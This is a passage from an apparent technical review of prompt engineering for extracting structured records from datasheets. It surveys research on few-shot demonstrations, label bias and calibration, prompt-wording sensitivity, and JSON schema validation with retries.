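The models in between were less predictable. With demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 10.3 points from 86.9%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 16.3 points from 78.2%, while the August version started at 89.0% and barely changed. Demonstrations that help one version of a model may therefore not help the next.

### When demonstrations supply missing knowledge

Demonstrations still produce large gains in correctness when they contain information that the model lacks. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, asked models multiple-choice questions about microscope images. On 506 questions about alloys, steel and crystal defects, GPT-4o rose from 52.17% zero-shot to 73.52% with 16 demonstrations, while human specialists scored 88.93%. The models only had to return the letter of an option, so better formatting is unlikely to explain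 the 21-point gain. More likely, the demonstrations showed GPT-4o what the specialists' categories look like. With demonstrations, however, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were erratic and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026). The paper uses three codebooks, the manuals that researchers give to people who classify text. One covers promises in chat messages, and the other two cover how many steps ahead a player reasons about other players, in a voting game and in coordination games. The paper compares a one-line definition of the categories with the full codebook text, each with and without the codebook's worked examples. Every prompt asked for the same JSON format, so differences in agreement reflect the prompts' content. The table shows GPT 5.4's agreement with human annotators. The second row is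 calculated by adding the reported gains to the first.

| Prompt | Promises, 21 demonstrations (%) | Voting game, 13 demonstrations (%) | Coordination games, 5 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definition | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One-line definition and demonstrations | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text and demonstrations | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

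On the two strategy tasks, demonstrations and written rules could largely substitute for each other. Adding demonstrations to a prompt that already contained the full text gained 2.6 and 0.7 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. On the promise task, the full text added almost nothing to the one-line definition, but demonstrations added 14 points on top of the full text. The other three models, GPT 5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, also gained about 8 to 20 points on that task. "Promise" is an everyday word, and perhaps the annotators applied it in a way that is easier to show with examples than to define.

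Extra reasoning did not substitute for either. On the voting game, setting reasoning to high with only the one-line definition lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas demonstrations raised it by 37.4. The absolute accuracy figures may be too high, because Çelebi and Penczynski scored only messages on which two annotators had agreed, and the messages they left out were probably harder.

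### How many

Longer context windows let researchers try far more demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to a few thousand. Accuracy improved on many tasks, including planning problems and translation into Kurdish and Tamil. Large numbers of demonstrations could also overcome biases from training. When the researchers rotated the labels of a financial sentiment test, accuracy was poor with a few demonstrations but approached the normal level with many. Kossen and colleagues had found no such recovery in smaller models whose windows held fewer demonstrations.

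Adding more demonstrations did not always help, however. On one news-summary dataset, Gemini's scores declined beyond about 50 demonstrations, and some summaries contained invented dates and times even though the demonstrated summaries had none. Such an error would be serious in a database record, because an invented value looks the same as a real one.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that open models kept improving into the thousands of demonstrations on classification tasks with many possible labels. A prompt for such a task needs many demonstrations just to show each label once. Extra demonstrations can add less when a task has few labels and a clear rule. In Çelebi and Penczynski's codebook experiment, adding demonstrations to the full text helped most where the codebook had about ten per category and least where it had about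 one. The tasks also differed in kind, so they could not tell how much the number of demonstrations mattered.

Length also limits the number of demonstrations. Twenty complete datasheets, each as long as the longest one Ye and Lin tested, would add 1,300 pages to every call. A developer can avoid this by using single paragraphs as demonstrations, as in the running example, but these do not show how to find the right paragraph in a long document.

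### Which ones

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing different demonstrations for each new input. Their method converts the labelled examples and the new input into vectors that reflect their meaning, then puts the examples nearest to the input into the prompt. On Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, this raised GPT-3's exact-match score from 28.6% with random demonstrations to 41.6%.

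Later results are less favourable. Bertsch and colleagues found that the advantage of retrieval shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, since a large random set already contains some similar examples. Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations for mathematics problems, including nearest neighbours, the solutions with the most steps, sets picked for variety, and random choice. For recent models, none reliably beat using no demonstrations, and the occasional gains were about 0.2 points. This is compatible with retrieval helping on trivia, because a similar trivia question can contain a useful fact, while a similar word problem mostly repeats a method the model already has.

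Retrieval makes more sense for datasheets than for word problems. Manufacturers tend to lay out their datasheets consistently, so a demonstration from the same manufacturer may show where to find the absolute maximum ratings. But if the new part is a close variant of the demonstrated one and the two texts differ in a single number, the model may copy the value from the demonstration. A developer who retrieves demonstrations should include such pairs in the test set.

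### Label bias, calibration and order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed how much the arrangement of a prompt could matter. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the four could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases:

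- Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often among the demonstrations.
- Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. In a topic test, the model answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

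Their correction, called contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability for that input. The method divides each label's probability for the real input x by its probability for the empty one, then turns the results back into probabilities q that add up to 1:

q(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), where r(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A")

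As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt makes the model give "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 when the input is "N/A". For a new review, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing each by its "N/A" probability gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is "negative". With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for answering "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

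Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) later found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating with "N/A" misses part of the bias, because the vocabulary of a field can favour a label. They instead measured the bias with random words from the task's texts. Some newer models correct part of the recency bias internally, through the heads that Gao and Gao call brakes.

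Neither method helps much with a whole record. Both need the probability of every possible answer, which is practical for a true-or-false field but not for a part number. A reasoning model adds another difficulty because the probability of its final label depends on the reasoning it has just written, and the input "N/A" gives it nothing comparable to reason about.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, searched directly for good demonstration orders. Four demonstrations have only 24 possible orders. Order affected large models as well as small ones, and an order that suited one model often failed on another. To rank the orders without more labelled data, the researchers had the model generate artificial inputs and preferred orders under which its predictions were well spread across the labels. This removed orders that made the model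 give the same label almost every time, and it improved accuracy by a relative 13% across eleven classification tasks.

Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling demonstrations matters less when the prompt contains many of them, but their order can still affect results. When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 50 demonstrations of mathematics problems for Gemini 1.5 Pro, orders that worked well in one branch of mathematics did badly in another. No order is safe for every task, so it is practical to try several and check whether the records change.

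### What the model vendors recommend

The three largest American vendors mostly agree on how to use examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends them most strongly, calling them "one of the most reliable ways" to control format, tone and structure and saying they also improve accuracy. It advises developers to choose examples that resemble real inputs, cover edge cases and vary enough to prevent unintended patterns, and to use tags to separate them from the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* adds that developers should always pair examples with clear instructions, also to prevent unintended patterns. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, in a version written around GPT-5.5, recommends examples with a diverse range of inputs.

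They differ more on whether to begin with demonstrations. In a help article, OpenAI advises developers to start zero-shot, then try few-shot prompting, and fine-tune only if both fail. Its advice for reasoning models, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, was "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". That wording dates from the o1 and o3 generation, and OpenAI now files *Reasoning best practices*, its guide to o3 and similar models, under legacy products. Anthropic recommends examples for its reasoning models too, each giving a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.

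Advice on how many examples to use has become more cautious. Anthropic's older page *Multishot prompting* recommended three to five and added "More examples = better performance". The company's current section on examples gives no number. Google Cloud suggests experimenting with the number and warns that too many examples can make the model fit its answers too closely to them.

None of these passages includes test results, but most of the advice is consistent with the research. OpenAI's order of work fits the mathematics results, and Google's insistence on instructions fits the codebook results, where written rules produced most of the improvement on two of the three tasks. Google's illustration shows how much a demonstration can convey by accident. The prompt extracts a phone's specifications as JSON, with one demonstration added to make the field names lowercase. The new output has lowercase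 names, but it also has a "product" field that appears in neither the zero-shot output nor the instruction.

### A procedure for the datasheet task

For the datasheet extractor, the evidence supports starting without demonstrations and adding them only for errors that remain:

1. Write the house rules into the instruction. The voltage field takes the top of the recommended range and never the absolute maximum, and any field that the text does not settle gets null, JSON's marker for an empty value.
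2. Run this zero-shot prompt on datasheets with hand-checked records. Count replies that the program cannot read separately from wrong values.
3. If only the format fails, fix the format directly, since demonstrations are a slow way to teach it.
4. If values are wrong, group the errors by cause and make the rule behind each group clearer. Add a demonstration for each cause that persists, using datasheets from outside the test set.
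5. Run the new prompt on the same test set and list the records that changed in each direction. A prompt that fixes 14 records and breaks four has a better average, but the four may contain a new and more dangerous kind of error.
6. Repeat with the demonstrations in several orders, and run the zero-shot comparison again whenever the model changes.

Suppose the zero-shot run shows that the model writes false whenever a datasheet does not mention RoHS, even though the instruction asks for null. Neither demonstration in the original prompt covers this case, so the developer needs one with the field missing:

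```
Text: The PL240 pressure sensor operates from 3.0 V to 3.6 V and from
-20 °C to 85 °C.
Record: {"part_number": "PL240", "max_operating_voltage_v": 3.6,
 "min_temp_c": -20, "max_temp_c": 85, "rohs_compliant": null}
```

This demonstration's text gives no absolute maximum, so it also rules out interpreting the original pair as examples of choosing the second-highest voltage. It does not show the difference between a recommended limit and an absolute maximum. If the model also confuses those two, the prompt still needs at least one of the original demonstrations.

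With all three in place, true, false and null each appear once, so no label is in the majority. Putting the PL240 last could still bias an older or smaller model towards null, which the runs with different orders would show. The test set should also include datasheets that confirm compliance in less obvious words, such as "meets Directive 2011/65/EU", the legal name of the current RoHS rules. A model that has just seen null accepted as an answer may also give null for these datasheets, and the engineer would lose a value that was in the text.

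## How much wording and layout change the result

Editing a prompt can change the record a model produces even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. For example, a developer might reorder the demonstrations, ask for the "highest recommended supply voltage" instead of the "top of the recommended supply range", or write "RECORD -" instead of "Record:". Prompt sensitivity is how much the results change under such edits. Researchers disagree about how large it is, partly because they measure it differently.

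### Stable averages and unstable records

In this invented example, a model reads the maximum operating voltage from five datasheets, using three prompts with the same meaning.

| Datasheet | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

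All three prompts have the same accuracy, so the range (highest accuracy minus lowest) and the standard deviation are both zero. But three of the five records (60%) are correct under some prompts and wrong under others. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that wording doesn't matter, even though it determines which part gets a wrong voltage. Comparing the three answers for each datasheet would reveal all three unstable records, even without an answer key, but it would miss a record that every prompt gets wrong in the same way.

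Two highly accurate prompts can give different answers on only a few items, because the share that differs cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Prompts A and B are each wrong on 20% of the items, so they can differ on at most 40%, and here they differ on datasheets 4 and 5. Two prompts with 99% accuracy can differ on at most 2%.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of the results into a part due to the items and a part due to the prompts. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

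Var(Y) = variance of the items' averages + average of the variances within each item

In the example, this gives 0.160 = 0.027 + 0.133. The prompts account for 83% of the variance, although the accuracy never moves.

Rank correlation matters to someone choosing between models. For K models, Spearman's version uses the difference d between each model's ranks under two prompts:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

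Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two prompts rank the models identically and −1 when they reverse the order. Suppose one of four models ranks second under both prompts, while the other three score 100%, 60% and 40% under prompt A, and 60%, 100% and 40% under prompt B. Two models swap first and third place, so the sum of squared rank differences, Σd², is 8 and ρ is only 0.2.

### Evidence of large swings

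In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the prompt's separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering, keeping the same demonstrations in the same order. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks on LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. On a task that asks what type of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56, across 320 layouts.

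Layouts that worked well for one model often failed on another. Developers also could not rely on improving a layout step by step. When the researchers made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how rewording instructions changes results, using more than 175 paraphrases for a typical task. It covered 16 open models of up to 15 billion parameters and, on a smaller scale, four OpenAI models. On a task that asks for a word without a given letter, ending the instruction with a colon instead of a full stop raised Nous-Hermes-13B's accuracy from 4% to 65%. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for a "term" instead of a "word" lowered its accuracy from 81% to 42%, though the two instructions may not be fully equivalent because a term can be several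 words long.

Changing the instruction also changed how the models ranked. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every instruction and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common. W was at most 0.54 on 10 simple language tasks, and it exceeded 0.85 on only two of 15 harder tasks.

The range in accuracy between the best and worst prompts grows with the number of prompts tried, and small test sets also inflate it. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is run on its own random 100 items, the range will typically be about 12 points by chance alone. But chance cannot explain swings of 60 or 70 points.

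Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a mechanism. They treat the log probability of the next token as a function of the model's internal vector for the prompt. If two equivalent prompts have vectors h₀ and h₁ that lie close together, then approximately:

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the vector. An image classifier brings pictures of the same class closer together in its middle layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B the vectors of equivalent prompts moved apart, from a distance near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The upper limit on the change in the output therefore rose through the layers. However, a high limit doesn't prove that a large change occurs, and the approximation is only reliable while the vectors are close. Liu and Chu also forced the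 distance to zero at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters.

### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, as Brown and colleagues did, and open questions by extracting the answer with fixed rules. Both methods can miss a correct reply, as did the test scripts that Cheng and colleagues corrected.

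Hua and colleagues tested 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks with seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored the results with rigid methods where these existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which compared each reply with the correct answer, given the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge.

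The judge also made model rankings more stable. The last column below comes from a separate check, in which people marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. They marked Gemma-2's answers for the first three benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini's for the rest.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 prompts |
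|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The rigid scorer for MATH used algebra software to recognise equal expressions written in different ways, and it was as stable as the judge. The instability therefore comes from crude rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general.

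A model judge can be unreliable too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again which of two responses was better. Comparing a reply with a known answer is easier, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same ARC-Challenge results with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The human marks also agreed closely with the judge's.

Hua and colleagues' argument is convincing for averages but much weaker for single answers. As evidence of stability, they cite the 12 prompts' agreement on correctness for 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks. But this means rewording changed whether the answer was correct on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions in GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's average hardly moved, yet results changed for 14% of the questions in the human check, much as in the five-datasheet example.

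*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which answered each question 100 times per prompt. Polite and commanding prompts produced large differences on some questions, but these disappeared when averaged across all questions. The report picked out the ten largest gaps without correcting for the number of questions compared, so those gaps are probably exaggerated.

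### When a program reads the reply

A judge can accept "5.5 V" for 5.5 because the content is correct, but a program that expects a bare number may reject the record. Hua and colleagues call this kind of mismatch an artifact of scoring, but it is a real failure in a pipeline that depends on such a program.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much results vary with the format a prompt requests when nothing enforces that format. Mehta placed questions from seven benchmarks in five wrappers, meaning different formatting instructions around the same question. The wrappers requested the bare answer, JSON, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or reasoning followed by the answer. Four models produced 140,000 replies in total. The Format Sensitivity Index is the range of accuracy across the wrappers, and a companion index is the range in the share of replies from which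 the scoring program could extract an answer.

| Model | Range of accuracy (points) | Range of readable replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use markdown, which chat programs use for formatting. Phi-4 still began 85.3% of its JSON replies with a markdown code fence, the line that opens a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and 0.7% counted as correct. In a regression that controlled for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, a ten-point rise in the share of readable replies went with about an eight-point rise in accuracy.

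These ranges are probably wider than a normal deployment would show. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a code fence and a record, or for reasoning before an answer. Repeated runs of the same prompt also gave more than one answer in 42.3% of cases.

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports a similar failure. Gemma 2 9B wrapped all 1,319 of its JSON replies to school mathematics problems in code fences, so none was valid. Adding explicit rules against fences and extra text raised output accuracy from 0% to about 80% on the validation set.

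The parser argument does not apply to every older finding. The 0.28 for Gemma-2 came from comparing the probabilities of answer options, which a datasheet extractor doesn't do. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored their open models the same way. Those numbers don't predict well how often a generated record will be unusable.

Unreadable replies are less dangerous than wrong values because the program detects them immediately and can remove a code fence or request a new reply. A more tolerant parser can turn an unreadable reply into a wrong value. If the model writes 5.5 as 5,5, a parser that treats commas as thousands separators will load 55.

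### Newer models and longer documents

Prompt wording has very little effect on the average accuracy of some reasoning models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert and a detailed method, and a third demanded only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. GPT-5 made so few errors that at most 2.6% of the questions could have switched between right and wrong across its first two prompts. Two small reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored between 56% and 64%, and Ku could not establish that their scores under the three prompts were equivalent to within two percentage points.

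Romanou and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to changes in the questions themselves. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they introduced typing errors, odd spacing and other changes to individual words. The most harmful of these changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

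Each prompt ran only once, so these losses include some variation between runs. The difference from Ku's results is still plausible, since Ku left the questions intact and let GPT-5 reason. Scanned datasheets can contain similar misspellings and broken words, so tests on clean documents may overstate performance.

The study closest to datasheet extraction is *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026). Murin extracted the same fields from hospital discharge summaries with three prompts: a prose description, a version that had the model quote supporting text first, and a questionnaire. The models were GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning and random sampling turned off. When GPT-5.4 chose the main reason for admission from 47 categories, changing the prompt changed its answer on about one summary in eight.

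Another 17 fields recorded whether something was present, with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented". In a larger sample run with GPT-5.4-nano, direct contradictions between "yes" and "no" made up only 1.9% of the disagreements. In 68.6% of them, one prompt produced "no" and another "not documented". Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

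κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Median kappa for GPT-5.4 was 0.68 with three values and 0.91 after merging "no" with "not documented". The RoHS field has the same problem separating false from null. Merging false and null would improve agreement but hide the difference between a non-compliant part and one whose compliance is unknown.

Murin's method is easy to copy because it needs no answer key. But it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so prompts that produce the same wrong answer look reliable.

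### Sensitive questions and harmful improvements

Sensitivity also depends on whether the question has a fixed answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge questions with survey questions about politics and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Its consistency score is the share of prompt variants that produce the most common answer to a question. The score averaged 0.849 on knowledge questions and 0.787 on survey questions. Paraphrasing had little effect, with a score of 0.913 across both types, while layout changes lowered the score to 0.808.

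Shuffling the answer options lowered consistency to 0.407, but this figure may be too low. Kamal and colleagues describe how they matched renamed option labels to the original answers, but not how they matched answers after shuffling. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option in its new position would count as inconsistent. Ku found that shuffling the options in the law school test had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

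These results suggest taking extra care with datasheet fields that require judgement. A part's operating voltage is usually stated in the text, but the model's answer on whether the part is "suitable for medical devices" may depend on how it interprets the request.

Some prompt edits add advice that sounds useful for any task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested such additions on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the extraction task, the model had to reply in pure JSON with the required fields, and in the citation task, it had to answer from supplied text and cite it. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

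| Addition to the basic prompt | Qwen, extraction | Qwen, citations | Llama, extraction | Llama, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| Generic rules after the task | 22 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 28 | 16 |
| General guidance that protects the task's own format rules | 25 | 21 | 29 | 16 |

The generic rules that fixed Qwen's extraction made its citations much worse. A developer who tested only extraction would have missed this and adopted the rules. Even the guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task lowered both models' citation results.

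With 30 cases per cell, Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that. The citation checks looked only for citation marks and expected words, so they do not show whether the sources supported the answers. Because the basic prompt was weak, the extraction gains were larger than a careful developer would see.

### Measuring one's own prompt

Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer can choose one layout that works and keep it. A pipeline with a fixed prompt doesn't need to perform well under hundreds of others. Its developer still needs to know which records depend on accidental wording, because those are also the records most likely to change after a harmless-looking edit. A test for the datasheet extractor could run as follows:

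1. Fix the model version, the settings and a set of hand-checked datasheets, including some with scanning errors. Use the same datasheets for every prompt and the same parser as in production.
2. Write five to ten variants that a colleague might plausibly have written. Change the wording, labels and spacing, and perhaps move a field's rule from the instruction into the schema, the formal description of the output. Check that the meaning stays the same. "Maximum voltage" is not equivalent to "maximum operating voltage", because it could refer to the absolute maximum.
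3. Run every variant twice. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses this design for model judges, giving each item to prompt A, to A again, to a reworded prompt B and to B again. If two runs of A differ on 4 of 200 voltages, and A and B differ on 18, the rewording accounts for roughly 14.
4. For each field, record the range of accuracy and the share of items whose correctness changes, again keeping unreadable replies apart from wrong values.
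5. If the changes cluster around one ambiguity, such as false against null, clarify the rule and run the variants again.
6. Choose the best variant and test it on new datasheets, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, since the winner of any comparison owes part of its score to luck.
7. Run two or three of the variants on a sample of unlabelled datasheets from production, and send the records on which they disagree to a person. Also check a few on which they agree, to look for shared mistakes.
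8. Keep the chosen prompt under version control and repeat the test after every edit, on every task that uses the edited text.

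## Asking for a format in the prompt and validating the reply

A prompt can ask for JSON, but the model may still return something else. Developers therefore usually put a loop around the model:

1. The prompt states the schema, with each field's type and limits.
2. A parser turns the reply into a data object or reports that the text is not valid JSON.
3. A validator checks the object against the schema.
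4. If either check fails, the program sends the model its own reply with the error message and asks for a corrected record. After a fixed number of retries, it passes the case to a person.

Vendors can also enforce a schema while the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, developers who use this feature do not need to validate or retry badly formatted replies. Verma (2026) disagrees in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, because JSON Schema, the standard language for writing such schemas, cannot express checks that compare fields, such as whether a part's minimum temperature is below its maximum.

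Suppose the developer of the datasheet extractor adds a field called `voltage_note`, which gives the evidence for the voltage in at most 60 characters. The model returns this record inside a markdown code fence:

```
{"part_number": "QV3318", "max_operating_voltage_v": 5.5,
 "min_temp_c": -40, "max_temp_c": 125, "rohs_compliant": true,
 "voltage_note": "Recommended input voltage is 2.5 V to 5.5 V; absolute maximum is 6.5 V."}
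```

Every value is correct, but a strict parser stops at the code fence, and the note has 71 characters. The table assumes the model fixes only the fault named in the error message.

| Attempt | Strict parser | Parser that removes the fence first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error: invalid JSON at line 1 | Error: `voltage_note` has 71 characters, limit 60 |
| 2 | Error: `voltage_note` has 71 characters, limit 60 | Accepted |
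| 3 | Accepted | |

With only one retry allowed, the strict version would lose a correct record.

### Similar failure rates, different faults

Verma ran this kind of loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, using general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and questions about company filings from FinanceBench. In each run, the model listed the entities in the question, gathered facts, and wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema and allowed up to three retries. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed. A program assigned each failure to one category, and it classified a reply wrapped in a code fence as a code-fence failure even if the content inside had another fault.

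| Recorded fault | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Record inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the record | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Empty reply | 1 | 0.1% |

The overall failure rate of 28.2% mostly reflects Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the rate is 9.3%. The three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 4.8 did best, failing on 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts.

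Three other models had similar failure rates for different reasons:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common fault | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier pattern | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length limit | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned | 72.5% |

A longer limit would help Sonnet 4.6 but not GPT-4o. The mix of failure causes also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on about 21% of attempts on each question set, but code fences accounted for 81% of its failures on HotpotQA and 25% on FinanceBench.

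### What the fences hid

When Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies, only 327 (48.0%) passed. The other 354 had a second fault, nearly always a broken length limit. Removing the fences was enough for 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640.

Haiku 4.5 put code fences around its JSON in all 475 first attempts, although the prompt prohibited them. After one error message, 240 of the second attempts passed and 165 still had fences. From the third attempt on, every failure was due to length. The model ran out of retries in 24 cases. In all of them, the first reply had already broken the same length limit as the last, but the strict parser reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received only one error message that mentioned length before its final attempt.

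Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages, but Verma did not test whether it leads to more repairs.

Loosening the schema helped only when it addressed the cause of the failures. Sonnet 4.6 had mostly failed by slightly exceeding the length limits, for example by writing 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. Verma raised the limits and rechecked the same 178 stored replies, so only the limits changed. Failures fell from 28 to 10, as all 18 length failures disappeared.

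Identifiers had to start with a lowercase letter and contain 3 to 31 characters. One GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit. After Verma allowed leading digits, such failures in two GPT-5.6 models fell from four to zero, but identifiers that were too long rose from four to ten. These counts are too small to show a trend, but they reveal a weakness in the schema. It used a single pattern for both rules, so the validator reported both faults as the same error.

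Verma also tried a stern prompt and a few-shot prompt on Haiku 4.5. The stern prompt used capitals and warned that the program would reject any reply starting with backticks. The few-shot prompt showed a correct output and one in a code fence, marked as wrong. Its samples had placeholder fields and no input text, so they demonstrated the format but not the task.

| Share of attempts | Original prompt | Stern | Few-shot |
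|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length fault, recorded category only | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length fault, including those inside fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The fourth row shows that the few-shot prompt mostly uncovered existing length faults, although the third row seems to show that it made replies longer. The table is weak evidence for choosing between the prompts, because Verma ran the two variants later, on 30 questions each, without matching them to the original runs.

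The study has other limits. Verma checked only the form of the records and did not test vendors' enforced schemas. Different length limits would produce a different mix of faults. In a blind check, Verma's labels matched the program's on only 69 of 100 failures, though 18 of the 31 mismatches were length faults, which are hard to confirm by eye.

### How many retries, and what to say in them

*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested retries prompted by error messages that name each faulty field and the rule it broke. Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote records for 320 constructed clinical cases, using a prompt that contained the schema and two sample outputs. Retries raised the share of valid records from 89.0% to 99.0%. Many of the faults were matters of convention, such as "BD" for twice daily where the schema required "BID".

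If every attempt failed independently with probability f, the share of records still invalid after r retries would be f^(r+1). Shen's records did not behave this way:

| Retries allowed | Invalid records out of 960 | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
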